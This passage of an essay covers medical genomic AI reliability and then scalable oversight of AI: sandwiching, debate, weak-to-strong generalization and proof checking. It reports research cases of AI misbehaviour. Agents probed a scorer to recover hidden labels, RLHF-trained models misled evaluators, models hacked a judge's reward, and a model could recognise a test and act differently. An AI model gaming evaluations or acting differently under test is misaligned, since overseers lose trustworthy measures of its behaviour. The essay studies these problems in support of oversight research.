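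Véliz and colleagues add that a reliable program can become unreliable. They imagine one that correctly learns that people living near a toxic factory tend to have more serious cancers. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the program may keep sending people who live nearby for unnecessary surgery, and this overtreatment is hard to detect in individual patients. Predictions about patients are more exposed to this problem than predictions about molecules, because a variant's effect on splicing does not depend on such changes in people's surroundings. For example, as genetic testing spreads from families with a disease to healthy people, a smaller share of the variants it finds will be harmful, so the same score will correspond to a lower probability of disease.

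In their response, Durán and Jongsma say that computational reliabilism was never meant to be a fixed formula and that researchers can add other indicators of reliability. They accept that how doctors should use such systems remains an open question. *On misconceptions in the ethical assessment of medical AI* (2026) is harsher and calls their argument technically unsound. It says that the ethics of medical AI should concentrate on rigorous validation and transparent measures of performance, which is close to what London asked for.

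*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) responds to a different objection, from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. He argues that a single very serious error can be enough to stop us calling a system reliable, even if such errors are too rare to affect its accuracy. One such error made the first Ariane 5 rocket destroy itself about 37 seconds after launch. Its engineers had reused software from Ariane 4, and one number was too large for the space the program allowed for it. Durán replies that such errors occur when one of the indicators of reliability is missing or inadequate. In this case, nobody had properly checked whether the old software suited the new rocket's flight path.

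Variant classification shows why a simple error count is not enough. Tejura and colleagues' workflow contradicted ClinVar in 67 cases, and in 62 of them it classified a pathogenic variant as benign. If missing a pathogenic variant is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, those 67 errors do as much harm as 563 false alarms. If 62 of the errors had been false alarms and 5 had been missed pathogenic variants, they would have done as much harm as 107 false alarms.

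Explanations can also matter because of how people respond to them. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) argues that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one they can't, and that designers should take this into account. Suppose doctors working alone are right 80% of the time. An opaque model is right 95% of the time, but doctors follow it in half of cases. An interpretable model is right 90% of the time, and doctors follow it in 90% of cases. If their choice of when to follow a model has nothing to do with whether it is right, the opaque model leads to correct decisions 87.5% of the time and the interpretable one 89%. London's conditions would reveal this difference, because a trial measures what happens when doctors use the system.

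### A threshold for acting

A justified belief in a prediction is not enough to decide what to do. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that predicts which premature babies will develop a dangerous infection. To be safe, some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups can accept the same prediction and differ only about how bad unnecessary treatment is compared with delayed treatment.

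Let p be the probability of disease. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, which means acting for someone who would have stayed well, and M the cost of a miss, which means not acting for someone who falls ill. The average costs are

cost of acting = (1 − p) × F

cost of not acting = p × M.

Acting costs less when

p > F ÷ (F + M).

M should include only the harm that acting would have prevented. If screening finds every cancer too late to treat, missing the chance to screen costs nothing. F and M must also be in the same units, which is difficult when one is a wasted afternoon and the other is a death, but only their ratio affects the threshold. The ratios below are invented for illustration:

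| Decision | Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Test the variant in a laboratory | 50 times | 2% |
| Offer extra screening | 9 times | 10% |
| Recommend preventive surgery | 1.5 times | 40% |

Now suppose that the only evidence about a variant is a predictor score worth 4 points, the most that ClinGen allows. Starting from a 10% prior, the variant has about a 67% chance of being pathogenic. This is not yet the probability of disease. If 30% of people with a pathogenic variant in this gene fall ill, compared with 3% of everyone else, the carrier's risk is

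0.67 × 0.30 + 0.33 × 0.03 ≈ 0.21, or 21%.

**Laboratory testing.** Here the relevant probability is that the variant is harmful. At 67%, it is far above the 2% threshold, but so is the 4.4% probability for an average rare missense variant in a disease gene. Following the rule would mean testing nearly every variant, which no laboratory can afford, so the laboratory should start with those most likely to be harmful. For this purpose, the model only has to put variants in roughly the right order, even if its scores are poor estimates of probability.

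The carrier's 21% risk is above the 10% threshold, so the rule favours offering extra screening. But the margin shrinks if screening prevents only half of the harm, because M then falls by half and the threshold rises to about 18%. It also shrinks if the model may not work for this patient. For example, if there is an even chance that the score is uninformative for people of the patient's ancestry, the probability that the variant is pathogenic falls to about 39% and the risk of disease falls to 13%. That risk is above the 10% threshold but below the 18% one.

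**Preventive surgery.** A risk of 21% is well below the 40% threshold, and a better predictor would not change the decision, because the risk would be only 30% even if the variant were certainly pathogenic. Evidence that the disease is more common among carriers could change it. If 70% of people with pathogenic variants in the gene fell ill, this carrier's risk would be about 48%, and the rule would favour surgery based on a computer score alone.

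Most surgeons would rightly reject that, because the rule compares only acting now with not acting at all. Suppose an assay correctly classifies 95% of pathogenic variants and 95% of benign ones, and its errors are unrelated to the predictor's. About 35% of patients in this position would get a normal result, which would lower their estimated risk of disease to about 9% and spare them the operation. With the costs in the table, running the assay first reduces the average cost by about a quarter of the cost of an unnecessary operation, so it is worth doing unless the assay costs more than that or the delay is dangerous.

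Some philosophers think that high stakes affect both what a person knows and what they should do. Schmidt and Blatt take this view seriously and argue that the required level of reliability should rise with the moral stakes. In the simpler calculation above, the carrier's risk is 21% whatever decision depends on it, and the stakes affect only the threshold.

The patient should have the main say in how heavily each possible harm counts. One person may see removal of the ovaries as a reasonable precaution, while another, who hopes to have children, may see it as a disaster. A developer who builds a cut-off into a program has made this judgement for both of them, usually without saying so. Véliz and colleagues' concern about hidden value judgements therefore applies to a simple variant score as much as to a treatment recommendation.

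### What laboratories and regulators do now

Google DeepMind states that AlphaGenome "has not been validated for, and is not approved for, any clinical use." The threshold rule suggests the same limit, because the AlphaGenome Atlas impact score does not give a probability of disease. The score can help a laboratory choose what to test, as it did with the *DNM1* variant, but it cannot show whether a patient's risk is above 10% or 40%. People will be strongly tempted to use it for more than choosing tests, because any academic researcher can look up a score for free on a website.

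Clinical laboratories already rely more heavily on missense predictors, because researchers have calibrated their scores. However, laboratories report a label instead of setting a separate threshold for each decision, and "likely pathogenic" requires a 90% probability whatever the doctor plans to do next. The 2015 ACMG/AMP guidelines also advise against basing clinical decisions on a variant of uncertain significance. This protects patients from weak evidence that a doctor might overrate, but it implies a judgement about how bad a missed case is compared with unnecessary screening. At the 30% penetrance used above, a variant that is 90% likely to be pathogenic gives a 27% risk of disease. A doctor who refuses to offer screening below that level treats a missed case as less than three times as bad as unnecessary screening.

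Benign labels can also conflict with the rule. A variant with one point of benign evidence counts as "likely benign". If the patient's symptoms had already made the chance that the variant is harmful 50%, that point lowers it only to 32%, and the risk of disease is about 12%. By the figures in the table, this patient should still be offered screening, but a doctor who sees only the label probably won't offer it.

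In the United States, the standards for using predictors come mostly from professional bodies. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to bring tests that laboratories develop for their own use under its rules for medical devices, but a federal court in Texas struck down the regulation in March 2025, and the agency withdrew it that September. Federal inspections of these laboratories cover staff, procedures and the accuracy of measurements, but do not require proof that a reported variant causes disease. In 2018, however, the FDA recognised ClinGen's expert classifications as valid evidence for developers seeking approval of genetic tests.

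Companies that sell interpretation software face different rules. A 2016 American law exempts some software that advises doctors, but only if the doctor can independently review the basis for each recommendation. A program that gives only an unexplained score would struggle to meet that condition, so Congress in effect sided with those who want predictions explained. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses signals from diagnostic tests, so some variant interpretation programs may not qualify even if they give reasons for their results.

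The European Union regulates this software more directly. Under rules that have applied since 2022, software intended to diagnose a genetic disease or predict someone's risk of one counts as a diagnostic device. Most genetic tests need approval from an independent assessor, much like the certifiers that Schmidt and Blatt recommend. Some older products have until the end of 2028 to comply, and hospitals can make and use their own tests under certain conditions. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, adds requirements for data quality and human oversight of AI in devices that need outside assessment, but these do not take effect before August 2027.

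Both systems depend heavily on what a developer says a product is for, so they largely don't cover a research database with a clear disclaimer. A company seeking approval for clinical use would also have to decide which version to submit, because tests of AlphaGenome do not show how often AlphaGenome 2 is wrong.

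## Supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors

General AI systems now write programs, proofs and research reports that the people who asked for them may be unable to judge. Someone who receives a million lines of complicated code cannot check it just by reading it, and the same is true of a stretch of DNA. AI researchers call this problem scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes it as supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires.

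The problem affects training as well as testing. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they show people several of a model's answers, ask which is best, and reward the model for producing more like it. If those people cannot tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, the training rewards both.

### Non-experts supervise, experts grade

To test a method of supervision, researchers need tasks that the supervisors cannot judge but someone else can. In 2021, the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching, which uses a model whose ability lies between that of non-experts and experts, for example in giving medical advice. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without help from the experts, who only grade the result at the end.

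Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version that used an answer key instead of experts. On specialised exam questions, people working alone got 57% right and the model alone got at most 66%. People who could question the model in a chat got 75%, well below the estimated 90% for experts. They were also overconfident. When their combined votes gave 99% confidence in an answer, that answer was right only 81% of the time.

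The participants may have done well without learning to spot the model's mistakes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that people were less likely to be right when they had a longer conversation with the model. They suggest that participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. Some simple arithmetic shows that this could be enough. A person who knows 43% of the answers and guesses among four choices on the others scores 57%. The model also got 57% when asked directly, so if the person accepts its answers instead of guessing, and it does equally well on those questions, the score becomes

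0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.75, or 75%.

That matches the observed result, but the strategy offers no protection once the model knows everything that its supervisors know.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two new studies in which participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. Neither of the simple methods they tested improved accuracy overall, though in one study, reading arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong. In the other, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

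Non-experts supervise a model better when the task depends on what they want. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), they guided a model towards expert-level requirements for a website, and training on their feedback alone improved the system. But people know something about what they want from a website, and nobody has comparable knowledge of what a non-coding variant does.

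### Two models argue before a judge

Debate is another proposed method. Two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge picks the winner. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on 507 people, who judged claims about science and technology outside their expertise. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Questioning a single AI adviser that argued for one side made no significant difference.

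This is an improvement, but guessing between two answers would give 50%. The 507 people were split among five experiments, and about 100 judges per experiment is too few to show that 57.6% is better than guessing. A weighted vote among several judges did better, at 65.3%. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although that fall could be due to chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) is more favourable to AI judges. On disputed claims about COVID-19, those that imitated particular kinds of people reached 78.5% with debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

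The success of oversight also depends on how much stronger the overseen system is. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) estimated how often a weaker system would successfully oversee one rated 400 points higher on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player with that advantage should score about 91%. The estimated success rate was 52% in debate and between 9% and 14% in three other games, one of which involved code with a hidden backdoor. The rates fell further as the overseen system became stronger. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production.

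### A weak model teaches a strong one

Experiments with people are slow, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human supervisor with a small model. Their design has three steps:

1. Train a weak model on correct labels, then have it label new examples. Some of its labels will be wrong.
2. Train a strong model on the weak model's labels.
3. Train another copy of the strong model on correct labels, to see how well it could have done.

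The strong model may learn to copy the weak one's mistakes. But if it already knows a lot about the task, flawed labels may be enough to show it what the task is. The share of the performance gap recovered measures how far this happens:

share recovered = (strong model with weak labels − weak model) ÷ (strong model with correct labels − weak model).

Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, the strong model trained on the weak model's labels 75%, and the strong model trained on correct labels 80%. The share of the gap recovered is (75 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60), or 75%.

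Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on language tasks using labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. This typically closed about half of the gap between the weaker model's performance and that of GPT-4 trained on correct labels. Reinforcing GPT-4's confidence in its own answers during training, even where they contradicted the weaker model's labels, raised this to nearly 80%. But on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to RLHF, they usually closed only about 10% of the gap.

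Later work found that the method can backfire when the supervisor labels unfamiliar data. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a weak model on ordinary photographs and had it label distorted ones. For 11 of 19 kinds of distortion, the strong model trained on these labels was worse than the weak model. In the example above, a strong model that fell to 55% would have recovered −25% of the gap. Jeon and colleagues got better results by using several weak models and having the strong model learn how much weight to give each. Without seeing any correct answers, it usually gave the most weight to the most accurate one. Combining the opinions of several clinical laboratories would help less if they all relied on the same database.

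In 2026, Anthropic had nine AI agents search for better methods. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap on a dataset of chatbot preferences. The agents recovered 97% within five days. Their best method also worked on mathematics and coding, but another failed on coding. A third method improved performance by half a percentage point on one of Anthropic's production models, which could have been noise.

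The agents also raised their scores without solving the problem, in ways none of the researchers had predicted. They could submit predictions as often as they liked and see each score, so they changed one answer at a time and checked whether the score rose. This revealed the hidden correct labels.

### What a test with known answers can show

Both designs depend on correct labels. Without them, researchers could not train the strong model in the third step or calculate the share recovered. Researchers can also use the labels in ways that a real supervisor could not. On language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that using correct labels to decide when to stop training raised the share recovered by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end. They acknowledge that this is cheating, and used it only to measure how much the strong model was learning from the supervisor's mistakes.

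A good result shows that a method works on tasks people can already grade. Applying it to harder tasks requires the same kind of inference as using thresholds set on well-understood variants to judge uncertain ones. Burns and colleagues give two reasons for caution. Future models may know human behaviour well enough to copy human errors more easily than today's strong models copy a weak model's errors. Today's models have also read many examples of people doing the test tasks well, but no such examples exist for tasks beyond human ability.

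Bad results are easier to interpret than good ones. If a method cannot help people catch errors in exam answers, developers have little reason to rely on it for harder tasks.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) suggests making the tests harder by using research problems that people solved only after the model's training data ended. This resembles testing a variant predictor on labels newer than the model. Such tests would assess judgement on realistic problems, but only on ones that people eventually solved.

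### Three differences from the genome

Experiments and patient outcomes eventually answer many questions about DNA, and a laboratory that discovers a mistake can correct the label and contact the family. Bowkis and colleagues argue that researchers cannot safely learn this way whether a very capable AI system will behave as intended. They would have to deploy it and wait, and a mistake could cause catastrophic harm before anyone corrected it. The difference is much smaller when AI does everyday work, because a faulty program often crashes and a forecast can be compared with what happened.

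Genome models are also not rewarded for convincing the people who assess them. AlphaGenome's training rewarded it for matching laboratory measurements, so its mistakes are not concentrated where reviewers are least likely to look. A model trained on human approval is rewarded whenever a judge accepts a wrong answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that this training taught models to persuade evaluators even when the answers were wrong. Rewarding correct answers had fewer such side effects.

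In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model as the judge. During training, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. A developer without an answer key would have seen only the rising approval. When the team added a critic that argued against each solution, the judge remained accurate for much longer. The trained model's best accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, about 45% of the way to the 77.3% achieved by training on correct answers. In early trials, the critic won nearly every time by writing at great length, so the team limited it to 150 words.

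Training missense predictors on clinical labels rewards them for repeating experts' mistakes. But they produce only a number, and cannot write an argument to persuade a doctor who doubts it.

Finally, a genetic variant has the same effect on splicing whether or not anyone is measuring it, but a language model may recognise a test and behave differently from how it would in ordinary use. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that writes a test for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of a hidden goal, and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model being tested could read the name and recognise the test. Developers also keep replacing their models, so a test result may soon describe a system that nobody uses, whereas the sickle-cell discovery of the 1950s still holds.

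### Proofs that a machine can check

In mathematics, people can confirm an AI system's work without reading it. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents rewrote a simplified version of it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that the work took 11 days and ran to 13 million lines, which would take a person about five months to read at one line per second, nonstop.

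Nobody has to check a proof by hand if a program can check it. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics except the one-line statement of the theorem. Lean accepted the proof, which uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and two independent checking programs confirmed it. One of them compared the theorem's statement with the version in the main public library of Lean mathematics, which matters because a flawless proof of the wrong statement would also pass.

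The checking software can have faults too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean that let the security company produce a short, bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Two ways of running one text-handling function gave different results, which created a contradiction, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. The bug was outside the kernel, the core of Lean that checks proofs, and the bogus proof relied on an extra axiom that anyone could find by listing the proof's assumptions. Lean's developers fixed the bug within five days. Mathematicians already rely heavily on the software. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that Tristan Buckmaster held back a result on fluid flow because Lean had not finished checking it.

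A proof checker works because a complete proof contains everything needed to show that the theorem follows from the axioms. Predictions about DNA don't come with such a proof, and neither does much of the work people want from general AI systems. A checker can confirm that a program meets an exact specification, but nobody knows how to write "this research plan is sound" or "this system is honest" as a statement that a proof checker such as Lean could check.

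### Which genomic practices carry over

Independent testing can also be used to supervise AI systems that outperform their supervisors, but it needs stricter safeguards when the system can search for weaknesses in the test. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions stopped agents from exploiting such weaknesses only when the limit was very low, such as about ten submissions across hundreds of hours of work. They recommend testing the agents' methods on entirely new datasets. The CAGI contests similarly use unpublished results and limit the number of entries.

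Developers can also state how strong their evidence is, for which tasks and for which version of a model. Like clinical laboratories, they need to be careful not to count the same evidence twice. If ten independent studies each double the odds that a system is safe, together they multiply the odds by 1,024, but if all ten rest on the same experiment, the odds only double. Bowkis and colleagues expect this mistake to be especially hard to avoid when AI agents do the research, because copies of one model share training data and may share errors.

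Delayed outcomes are useful for supervising a model wherever its mistakes are small enough to survive. A developer could record the model's forecasts, programs and scientific claims, score them when the results arrive, and base later training on those scores instead of the judges' first impressions. This would not help with decisions where the first serious failure might be irreversible.

Some genomic methods work only because a variant does not change in response to being tested. Once researchers have shown that an assay separates harmful from harmless variants in a gene, they can keep using it for years. But a test of an AI system's behaviour may stop working when the next model learns to recognise it. Inferring accuracy from human agreement is also riskier with AI systems, because training on human approval encourages a model to share its judges' errors. Developers can also train a model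 to pass consistency tests without making it more accurate. Even a large random sample of test questions may give a misleadingly low error rate if the model can detect that it is being tested.
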